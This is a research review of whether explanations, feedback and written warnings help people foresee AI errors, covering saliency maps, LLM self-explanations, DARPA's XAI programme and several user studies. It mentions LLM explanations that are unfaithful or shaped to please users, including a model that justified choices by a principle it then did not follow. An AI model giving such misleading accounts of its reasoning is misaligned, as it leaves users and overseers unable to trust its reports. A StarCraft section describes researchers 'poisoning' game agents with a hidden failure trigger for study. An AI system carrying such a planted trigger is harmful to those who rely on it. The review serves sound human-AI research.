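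A saliency map, meaning any map of the image regions that influenced an output, can be unclear even for a single case. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a dog's fur. The fur may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but have little to do with why the system chose "dog" over "cat". A user who doesn't know which comparison the map explains can't tell what the system got right. A map can also highlight exactly the right place, such as a clock, while the system misreads the time.

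A written explanation can be convincing without describing how the system reached its answer. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit decision explained by the applicant's stable employment, although the model doesn't use employment. Language models' explanations of their own answers have the same problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that errors, biases or a tendency to please the user can make them coherent but misleading. If an explanation sounds equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, it can't help users tell which it is.

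In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps contain any information about errors. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at two others, in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each Grad-CAM heat map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then combined this measure with the classifier's own confidence to detect errors. Adding the maps improved detection by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, the relation between a well-placed map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another, so a doctor who had learned to trust well-placed maps at the first hospital would have been misled at the second. A doctor might notice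 something in a map that this measure misses, but the result gives little reason to expect it.

Unlike these explanations, feedback lets people find out whether each answer was right and, over many cases, compare the failures with the successes.

### Evidence that explanations can help

The evidence on explanations is more mixed than the Vicki and grayscale studies suggest. Explanations clearly helped people in a battle game whose failures the researchers had planted, and two experiments from 2020 found that they also helped in image question-answering.

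In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people predicted whether a system would answer correctly and saw the result after each prediction. Five of the six groups also received explanations in alternating blocks. These groups predicted more accurately than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant when the system was wrong. They did so despite having less practice, with between 56 and 122 predictions per person compared with about 275 in the control group. However, some explanations drew on labels and descriptions that people had written for the pictures, so they contained information that did not come from the system. When the system was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted less accurately.

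Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, came closer to testing people's knowledge of the error boundary itself. Participants watched a system answer 100 questions, split equally among actions, attributes such as colour, objects, and counting. After every four questions, they ranked the four types by how well the system handled them. The researchers scored how closely these rankings matched the system's real accuracy, with 1 as a perfect match. For the more accurate of two systems, which was right on 88% of action questions and 60% of counting questions, the final score was 0.61 without attention maps and 0.92 with them. For the other system, the scores were 0.76 without the maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

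Each group had only ten people, so the size of the larger effect is uncertain. It is still the strongest of these results for local explanations, because it concerns kinds of cases rather than single answers. The design may explain why attention maps helped here and not with Vicki. Participants saw many maps from one system, for questions the experimenters had already sorted into several types, and only had to rank four categories. Vicki's users had to work out for themselves which pictures would cause trouble. The maps from the more accurate system also covered the relevant objects better.

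### Explanations written by language models

Newer studies mostly test language models, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out reasoning before it answers, and half were wrong.

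| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive whether or not the answer was right. But their figures also show a benefit from the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw the arguments for and against. With 25 people in each condition, differences of a few points could easily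 be chance. People who saw the arguments for and against did accept wrong answers least often, which matters more when mistakes are serious.

People again judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that explanations from a language model let people check answers faster but were associated with missing more of the AI's errors.

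Checking an AI's explanations can make them more useful. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people who had to judge an AI's answer about a picture they could not see, as blind users must. In one example, the AI said a photograph was taken at noon, citing shadows that showed the sun at its highest, although the clock in the picture showed it was afternoon. The researchers used a second AI system to test each visual detail in the explanation against the picture, and also measured whether the explanation ruled out other possible answers. Showing people a score that combined the two improved their judgments by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score applies to one answer at a time, so users learn which answer to doubt but not necessarily what kind of picture leads to wrong answers.

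Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether an explanation of one answer helps people predict the next. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Explanations of the first answer raised participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

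The participants' notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, such as that school lunch programmes serve only eligible students, but not when the follow-up changed a condition missing from the explanation. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One person wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, reasoning that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

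The best case for explanations from more recent models comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other AI models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the gain is:

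(A with explanation − A without explanation) ÷ (1 − A without explanation)

This is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes, calculated as in the last row of the Vicki table. It ranged from 11% to 37%, compared with about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants. Explanations also helped more when they came from the model itself than when they came from another model that had given the same answer, which suggests they contained some information about how the model itself decides.

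Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other path, it chose to swerve. The predictors were AI models, and people may learn less from the same explanations. Most importantly, the predictors were predicting the models' outputs, not their failures.

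## A battle game with planted failures: explanations that helped

DARPA, the US defence research agency that commissioned Mueller and colleagues' review, began a four-year Explainable AI programme in May 2017. One of its explicit aims was for users to know when a system will fail. Eleven teams built systems that produce explanations, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, led by the company Charles River Analytics, planted failures in an AI that plays a battle game and tested whether explanations helped people deal with them.

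### How DARPA stated the aim

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, lists what users should be able to say once a system explains its decisions. The list includes "I know when you succeed" and "I know when you fail", with "I know when to trust you" as a separate item. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which describes the first results, uses the wording "I know when you'll fail". This makes it clearer that the user should know in advance.

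DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives a practical reason for helping users foresee failures. People who test an autonomous vehicle have to decide how and when to use it in later missions, often in conditions it was not designed for. The call also ranks what explanations might achieve, roughly by difficulty. Explaining individual decisions is the most basic, explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model is more advanced, and enabling users to find and correct mistakes is the most sophisticated. Local explanations, such as the heat maps in the image question-answering studies, rank lowest.

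The programme's measures followed the aim less closely. Gunning's slides list "strength/weakness assessment" under mental models, next to predicting what the system will do and how the user should intervene. In a later table, Gunning and Aha define the measure of mental models as understanding the system and predicting its decisions in new situations, which is output prediction. Knowing when not to trust a recommendation appears under "appropriate trust and reliance".

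### Planted failures in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players command armies in real time. On Charles River's custom map, the player defends a central base with a squad of Marines, the game's basic infantry, and can control the squad or let an AI do it. The AI had learned to play through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed.

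*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how researchers "poisoned" such AIs to fail in defined situations. One AI stopped attacking when there were enemies in the bottom left quadrant of the map and the number of Marines was odd. Because the researchers had designed the failures themselves, they knew the exact error boundary, as Bansal and colleagues did with Marvin.

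Marvin's players saw each recommendation before choosing, but here players had to decide whether to switch the AI on before they saw what it would do. That makes predicting the AI's output much more useful. A player who expects the AI to stand still while enemies approach the base also knows it will fail, because standing still is obviously wrong.

The explanations were counterfactuals, statements of what the AI would have done if something had been different. To produce them, the team recorded several hundred episodes of play and described each situation with variables that people can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. They built a causal model, a statistical model of how these variables influence the AI's actions. For any action, the software searched for changes to the variables that would have led to a different action. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations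 for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in the DARPA programme's software toolkit, gives the example that the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

Players received these statements in an after-action review, a look back at a finished episode. Jeff Druce, who led the project, says in Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* that the explanations are meant for repeated use in training, so that users learn when they can trust an AI and apply that knowledge on later missions.

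A player could work out the planted rule from such statements. Suppose the AI stops attacking with seven Marines, and the player reads in the review that it would have attacked with six. The player might conclude that the AI fails when it has too many Marines. In another battle it stops with nine, and the player reads that it would have attacked with ten. That rules out "too many" and suggests odd numbers. A third statement, that the AI would have attacked if the bottom left had been empty, gives the other condition. Each statement is still a local explanation, but it names a condition that the player can check in the next battle, whereas a player looking at a heat map has to guess the condition.

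### What the players learned

The researchers compared a baseline with results before and after explanations. According to Charles River Analytics' project page *CAMEL*, named after the explanation method, participants formed more accurate mental models of the AI. They followed it more selectively, relying on it where it performed well and not where it performed poorly, and they scored higher. They also rated the explanations usable, useful and understandable.

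*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* also reports that users with better mental models made better choices about when to switch the AI on. Some of this could reflect skill at the game, since an experienced StarCraft player may be quicker both to spot a pattern and to win battles. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, and refers to a fuller account elsewhere. The company behind the project page has a contract worth nearly $8 million to develop the method. The results are good evidence that explanations can help people foresee and handle failures, but they don't show how much or how often.

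An earlier experiment by the same team was less encouraging. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) gave explanations from the same kind of causal model to 22 people who were working with a system that detects pedestrians in images. The explanations increased trust and acceptance but did not help people predict the system's output, so they would have seemed successful if the team had measured only trust.

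Other studies of game-playing AIs have also had mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found that combining two explanations placed a disproportionately high mental load on participants. In some situations, people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else. *CausalXRL* (2026) reported that people who could consult a causal model of a strategy-game agent's individual decisions answered questions about the agent more accurately. One expert said the model's arrows between causes and effects gave more confidence in predicting the agent's next moves than SHAP, a common method that scores each input's contribution.

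### Changing the situation so that the AI works

The StarCraft players decided when to use the AI, and those with better mental models also repositioned their units to avoid triggering the planted failure, so that the AI could keep fighting. Marvin's players could not avoid failures this way, because they could not change an object's size or shape.

To see what this option is worth, suppose a player fights 100 battles. Enemies enter the bottom left in 40 of them, and the number of Marines is odd in half of those, so the AI would fail in 20. As before, a success earns 4 cents, a failure loses 16 cents, and not using the AI earns nothing. Repositioning costs 1 cent per battle and always keeps enemies out of the bottom left.

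| What the player knows | What the player does | Earnings over 100 battles |
|---|---|---|
| The AI succeeds 80% of the time | Always uses it, or never does | $0 |
| Enemies in the bottom left can make it fail | Leaves it off in 40 battles | $2.40 |
| Enemies in the bottom left and an odd number of Marines make it fail | Leaves it off in 20 battles | $3.20 |
| Enemies in the bottom left can make it fail | Repositions in 40 battles and always uses it | $3.60 |
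| Enemies in the bottom left and an odd number of Marines make it fail | Repositions in 20 battles and always uses it | $3.80 |

A player who knows only half of the rule but can reposition earns more than $3.20, the most that accepting or rejecting answers could earn. The failure occurs only when both conditions hold, so removing either one prevents it. This player repositions more often than necessary, but each repositioning costs only a cent.

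A mistaken rule is more dangerous. Suppose a player thinks the AI fails with seven or more Marines. Leaving the AI off when there are seven does no harm. But if the player sends two Marines away and switches the AI on, five remain, which is still an odd number, and the AI stops attacking. Under these payoffs, a workaround that costs 1 cent is worthwhile only if the AI then succeeds more than 85% of the time. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* warns that people form wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and that these are often hard to correct.

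Workarounds also require some control over the condition that causes the failure. A doctor can order another image if the program misreads blurred X-rays, but if it does badly on patients over eighty, the doctor can only decide whether to rely on it. Two equally predictable failures can therefore have very different consequences, depending on whether the user can change what triggers them. Gunning's slides allowed for this by listing "How do I intervene" as a prediction that users should be able to make.

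### Would a simpler AI be a better partner?

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better partner than a stronger one that people can't understand. This goes further than Bansal and colleagues' advice to prefer errors that fit short rules. It also accepts a trade-off between accuracy and explainability that DARPA's programme had hoped to soften. The programme's call for proposals described this tension and asked for methods that would improve explainability while keeping performance high.

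The battle example gives a sense of how much capability might be worth giving up for foreseeable failures. A stronger AI might fail less often than the one that fails in 20 battles, but in ways that are impossible to foresee. It would need to succeed in 96 of 100 battles for its user to earn as much as a fully informed player who can only switch the weaker AI off, and in 99 to match one who can also reposition. If a failure cost only 4 cents instead of 16, the figures would be 90 and 98. The case for the weaker AI is therefore strongest when failures are expensive and the user can do something about them.

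This comparison favours the simpler AI because it assumes that the user already knows the whole rule, which in practice someone has to discover. An AI's failures can also be complicated even when its behaviour is simple. An AI that always attacks the nearest enemy is easy to describe, but whether that is a mistake in a given battle may depend on terrain, timing and the enemy's plans. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

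### Planted and natural failures

The most serious doubt about the study is whether its results apply to failures that nobody planted. "Enemies in the bottom left and an odd number of Marines" is an exact rule with two conditions, but failures that arise from training may not follow any rule a person could state. For example, the team also studied an AI that had learned to play the old Atari game Amidar, and its natural failures followed no such rule. One of the paper's general lessons is that many AIs that seem to play well are so brittle that small changes make them fail, and are hard to explain.

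The planted rule also suited the method because its conditions, the location of enemies and the number of Marines, were much like the variables in the causal model. If a failure depended on something that the variables left out, no counterfactual could include it. The causal model's accuracy, which XAITK reports as more than 99% on episodes held back for testing, does not rule out this problem, because a model that accurate could still miss a failure that affects fewer than one decision in a hundred.

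A popular illustration of explainable AI has the same weakness. In an interview with AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, Gunning described a system that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow, and said that seeing where it paid attention would show users where it might make mistakes. In the well-known version of this experiment, the researchers deliberately chose training pictures that would produce the fault. Research on teams of people and AI agents has this problem too. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) write in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* that studies of explanations in this area have relied on hand-written behaviour in custom-made environments, which limits how far their results generalise.

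In one respect, though, the planted failure was probably harder to learn than many natural ones. Players might guess without any help that an AI does badly when outnumbered, but nobody would expect it to fight worse with seven Marines than with six. Li and Steyvers found that people struggle with patterns that contradict their expectations. Explanations can therefore help more with an arbitrary rule than with a failure that players could have worked out from experience.

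A fairer test would use an AI with no planted failures. Researchers could run it through thousands of battles, record where it lost, and then check whether explanations helped people predict losses in new ones. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this kind of work, which lets people replay and analyse what an AI teammate did in Minecraft. Explanations could be useful even if the failures followed no exact rule. Marvin's players learned to avoid a group of objects even though the AI was sometimes right about them, and a StarCraft player could likewise leave the AI off in a kind of battle that it usually loses.

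## Written warnings: descriptions of error-prone groups and a skin-lesion study

The StarCraft players had to work out the planted rule from explanations of single battles, and Marvin's players had to make mistakes before they learned where it failed. A developer who already knows where a system fails can simply tell its users. Users can learn more from some warnings than from others. A user who reads "this program is often wrong about short reviews" knows which cases to doubt, but one who reads "small changes to a photograph can alter the result" learns only that the program is fragile, not which photographs it gets wrong.

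### Telling users which cases to doubt

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings they call behaviour descriptions, which state how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. These descriptions do not explain the AI's output, so developers can write them without knowing why the AI fails.

The researchers hired 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly because they failed an attention check.

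The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers control its errors. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was wrong on one of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten came from two groups on which it often failed, and it was wrong on three of the five cases in one group and four of the five in the other. Descriptions appeared only beside these ten cases. In the review task, the descriptions gave the AI's accuracy for that type of review, such as 20%, and in the other two tasks they gave the rate at which it confused two classes. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%).

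| Task | Groups on which the AI often failed | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher |

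People were already right about 90% of the time on satellite images, so a much less accurate AI could do little to improve their accuracy. In the other two tasks, the gains were relative to people working alone. People with descriptions did not have significantly higher overall accuracy in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the overall figures don't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

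### Correcting errors or relying more elsewhere

The best evidence that the descriptions help comes from the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart, but those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did significantly worse because they tended to follow its mistakes. People who also saw descriptions did not have this problem. Cabrera and colleagues had expected most of the benefit to come from people correcting the AI's mistakes in this way, but they found this effect in only one of the six error-prone groups.

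More of the gain came from the 20 ordinary cases. In the review task, people's accuracy on these cases was about 14 points higher with the AI alone, and about 21 points higher with the AI and descriptions, than without the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who can assign an AI's errors to known groups see it as more reliable on everything else, so they accept more of its answers. This explanation is plausible, but the difference of about 7 points between the two AI conditions was not statistically significant.

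The review task also shows that people can have useful information and not use it. A review is either truthful or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. A person who reversed every answer in the two named groups and accepted all the others would have been right on 26 of 30 cases, or 87%. People with descriptions averaged about 70%, less than the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when it was likely to be wrong. The woodpecker description was easier to use because it named both species and people could check the picture.

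The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have missed the improvement on woodpeckers.

This task was easier than foreseeing a failure in ordinary use, because the software identified which cases belonged to a group and showed the description beside them. Nobody had to remember the groups or recognise their members.

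### Finding the groups automatically

With a real system, someone first has to discover the error-prone groups. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, showed people selected examples and asked them to draw their own lessons about when to rely on an AI. Participants who drew the right lessons performed better, but only half of all participants described the groups accurately. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore automated the descriptions. In their main test, people looked at blurred pictures taken from a car and decided, with an AI's help, whether there was a traffic light.

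The method begins by recording what people do without training. Twenty-five people judged pictures, first on their own and then with the AI. The researchers used 400 examples from this stage to train programs to estimate how people would judge other pictures and whether they would use the AI's answer.

Next, a model called CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures and texts with similar meanings are close together. A group of similar pictures then forms a region in this space. If e is a picture's embedding and a is the AI's output, the picture belongs to the region when:

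‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

Here c is the centre of the region and γ is its radius. The weights w multiply each number separately, which sets how much that number counts towards the distance.

The software then searches for regions where a single piece of advice, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would help most:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the advice

Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 similar pictures and the AI makes 15. Telling them to use the AI on these pictures would prevent 15 errors. The software also limits the size of a region and requires the same advice to suit most pictures in it.

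These regions show where people currently rely on the AI too much or too little, which is not the same as where the AI fails. If the AI often fails on a certain kind of picture but people already ignore it there, the gain is zero and the software leaves that kind out. It may instead pick a region where the AI does well but people don't use it enough.

To describe a region, a language model receives captions for 15 pictures inside it and five outside, and writes a sentence that separates the two groups. The software then finds the outside picture that fits the sentence best and the inside picture that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and the model revises the sentence. In one example, a region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the search found a picture of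 a busy city street at night, the model corrected the description.

Finally, users learn the regions in a series of lessons. In each lesson, they judge one picture from a region, with the AI's answer available, and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the advice, see how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more pictures from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

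### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. They recruited about 50 people for each condition of the traffic-light study.

| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
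| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice also shown on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, advice shown on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After simpler lessons on regions from another method | 80.4% | not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant improvement over people who used the AI without lessons. They had no effect on accuracy for exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, and that its one-sentence explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people already had a good clue about when to doubt it.

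People may not have improved on traffic lights because they had learned the regions. Accuracy was only 2.2 points lower after the simpler lessons, which gave practice and feedback without descriptions, and that difference could easily be chance. Many of the descriptions were also too vague to use. One of the ten regions was described as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any picture taken from a car. The exam regions had much clearer descriptions, such as questions about sociology or anatomy, but the lessons didn't help there.

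People may instead have learned to use the AI more. The share of pictures on which they pressed the button for the AI's answer rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Using it more would have helped if they had previously relied on it too little, even if they could not tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Mozannar and colleagues also simulated an AI and a human with known weak areas, then compared the regions that the software found with those areas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the regions scored 0.02 for road pictures and 0.17 for exam questions. Regions can therefore produce useful advice on average even when they poorly match the groups that cause the errors.

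Even an accurate description can be impossible to apply. Before using the AI, all participants saw a card with its accuracy on several kinds of picture, including 62% on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% on pictures with none. Someone trying to find out whether a picture contains a traffic light can't use those categories to decide when to doubt the AI. The Stall Catchers players had the same difficulty.

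*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) came closer to testing foresight, because it measured how well people could anticipate a language model's failures rather than their combined accuracy with it. Teaching people about failure patterns improved their predictions in ten exam subjects and made them worse in four. One difficulty was telling whether a particular question fit a group's description. A person may know that a model does badly on "problems that need several steps" and still not recognise that a question is one of them.

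*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared written documentation, joint practice and no preparation among 60 people who worked with an AI on a simulated surveillance mission. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but became too cautious to reach high scores. The researchers recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration.

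### A warning that the system is fragile

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested the vaguer kind of warning on 418 people, a sample meant to represent the UK population. The AI was a classifier that estimates whether a skin lesion is a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Participants judged how far to trust the classifier's predictions for 15 lesions, but did not make diagnoses themselves.

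For each lesion, participants saw a photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, with an expert's outline of the lesion. They also saw a reliability score, which measures how familiar the image is to the classifier.

*SkinSplain*, by Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, describes how this score is calculated. The classifier processes an image in a series of layers, each of which represents the image as a list of numbers. At every layer, the software finds the training images with the most similar numbers, then measures how consistent the results are across layers. If an image resembled harmless moles at one layer and melanomas at the next, its score would be lower.

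The reliability score warns users when an image differs from the training data, which a layperson couldn't check. But the classifier can misjudge a familiar image or be right about an unfamiliar one. The score can also conflict with the other information. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map closely matched the expert's outline, but the reliability score was 11. A user who saw this had a reason to be careful but still didn't know whether the prediction was wrong.

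Ventura and colleagues divided participants at random into five onboarding groups:

| Group | What participants saw before the 15 cases |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitation | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that small rotations, blurring or changes in brightness can greatly alter the prediction, even though the lesion is the same |

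All groups also learned the classifier's overall accuracy. Separately, the researchers assigned each person to one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, an unconfident one, and cases in which the scores and heat map conflicted. The classifier was more accurate on some sets than on others.

After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus. Everyone also completed a general questionnaire about trust in the system before and after the task.

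Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by calculating how far each person's judgments were from six measures of the classifier's performance. These included its accuracy on the cases the person saw and its recall, the share of melanomas it detected.

### The warned group trusted the classifier more

On the case-by-case sliders, people who saw the limitation demonstration gave an average trust rating of 73, compared with 67 in the low-information group. The gap was still 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences such as people's general readiness to trust AI. People who saw the demonstration also estimated the classifier's accuracy about 6 points higher. On the general questionnaire, the difference in trust disappeared after the same adjustments. It made no difference whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples.

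Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the limitation disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only on the case-by-case measures. The low-information and limitation groups differed significantly on three of the six measures of calibration for trust and on four for estimated accuracy, but the researchers call these differences inconsistent. They also don't state in the main text whether the warned group's judgments moved closer to the classifier's real performance or further from it. A six-point increase in trust would be an improvement only for someone who had been underrating the classifier.

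A demonstration of fragility could raise trust because people take it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, found that some participants interpreted AI disclaimers this way and trusted the content more. The demonstration could also have raised trust for a more sensible reason. It used photographs that the researchers had altered, while the 15 cases came from the ordinary test images, so a person who had learned that blur and poor lighting cause trouble could reasonably trust a clear, well-lit picture more. The skin-lesion study can't show which explanation is right.

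Experience with 15 cases did not noticeably improve calibration. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant after adjusting for onboarding group. The researchers could not fit a reliable model of how calibration changed over time, so a modest improvement is possible. Participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were wrong. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback also failed to adjust to an unreliable adviser.

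### Did the cases matter more than the warning?

Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases mattered more than the onboarding. The table shows the share of variation between people's judgments that the set explained, and the additional share that the onboarding explained after accounting for the set.

| Judgment | Explained by the set of cases | Added by onboarding |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case trust | 6.4% | 5.4% |
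| Case-by-case accuracy estimate | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Calibration of case-by-case trust | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Calibration of case-by-case accuracy estimate | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Calibration of general trust questionnaire | 12.4% | 1.5% |

The set of cases has a large effect only in the three calibration rows, and at least part of this follows from how the researchers measured calibration. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70, whatever they see. People whose classifier was right on 70% of their cases are then perfectly calibrated, while people whose classifier was right on 50% are 20 points off. The set of cases explains all of this difference, even though it didn't affect anyone's rating. If everyone's rating had matched their classifier's accuracy, everyone would have been 0 points off and the set would have explained nothing.

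Ventura and colleagues interpret the larger figures as a sign that participants noticed how well the classifier did on their cases, but the figures are at least as consistent with participants mostly not noticing. The raw ratings in the first two rows don't have this ambiguity, and the cases and the onboarding affected them about equally.

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy also rose and fell closely together, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers combined trust and trustworthiness into one measure. The accuracy slider came closest to asking people to predict failures, but many participants may have used it to record the same general impression.

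### Why more trust, or less, does not show foresight

Suppose the classifier is right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, and three people rate their trust in each prediction.

| Person | Average rating on the 11 right predictions | Average rating on the 4 wrong predictions | Average over all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Ben | 90 | 27 | 73 |
| Carla | 65 | 95 | 73 |

All three have calibrated trust on average, but only Ben can tell where the classifier fails. Ana can't distinguish the wrong predictions from the right ones, and Carla trusts the wrong ones most. A warning that lowered all of their ratings by ten points would change their calibration without helping any of them find an error.

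A better measure is the difference between a person's ratings of right and wrong predictions, which is 0 for Ana, 63 for Ben and −30 for Carla. Ventura and colleagues collected a rating for every case and have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate this difference. But it still wouldn't fairly test the limitation warning, which concerned rotation, blur and brightness, unless some of the test photographs were blurred or badly lit. If the warning worked, people who received it would lower their ratings on those photographs more than other people did, and keep trusting the classifier on the rest.

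### Wording a warning that users can act on

Cabrera and colleagues followed three principles when writing their descriptions. A description should help people decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. It should be short and easy to remember. Developers should save descriptions for common or serious failures, because people stop reading warnings that appear constantly. In *The Transparency Trap*, some participants seemed to overlook standard AI disclaimers.

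The traffic-light card suggests that a warning must also describe a condition users can recognise before they know the right answer. "Less accurate on melanomas" does not meet this requirement, because the user is trying to find out whether the lesion is a melanoma. "Less accurate on blurred photographs" is more useful because the user can see the blur and take a sharper picture.

Katzke and colleagues cite a finding that ink marks from surgical pens can significantly change an AI's prediction about a skin lesion. A developer could turn this into a useful warning, such as "Clean off any pen marks before taking the photograph." Users could follow that instruction without understanding the classifier or changing how much they trust it in general.

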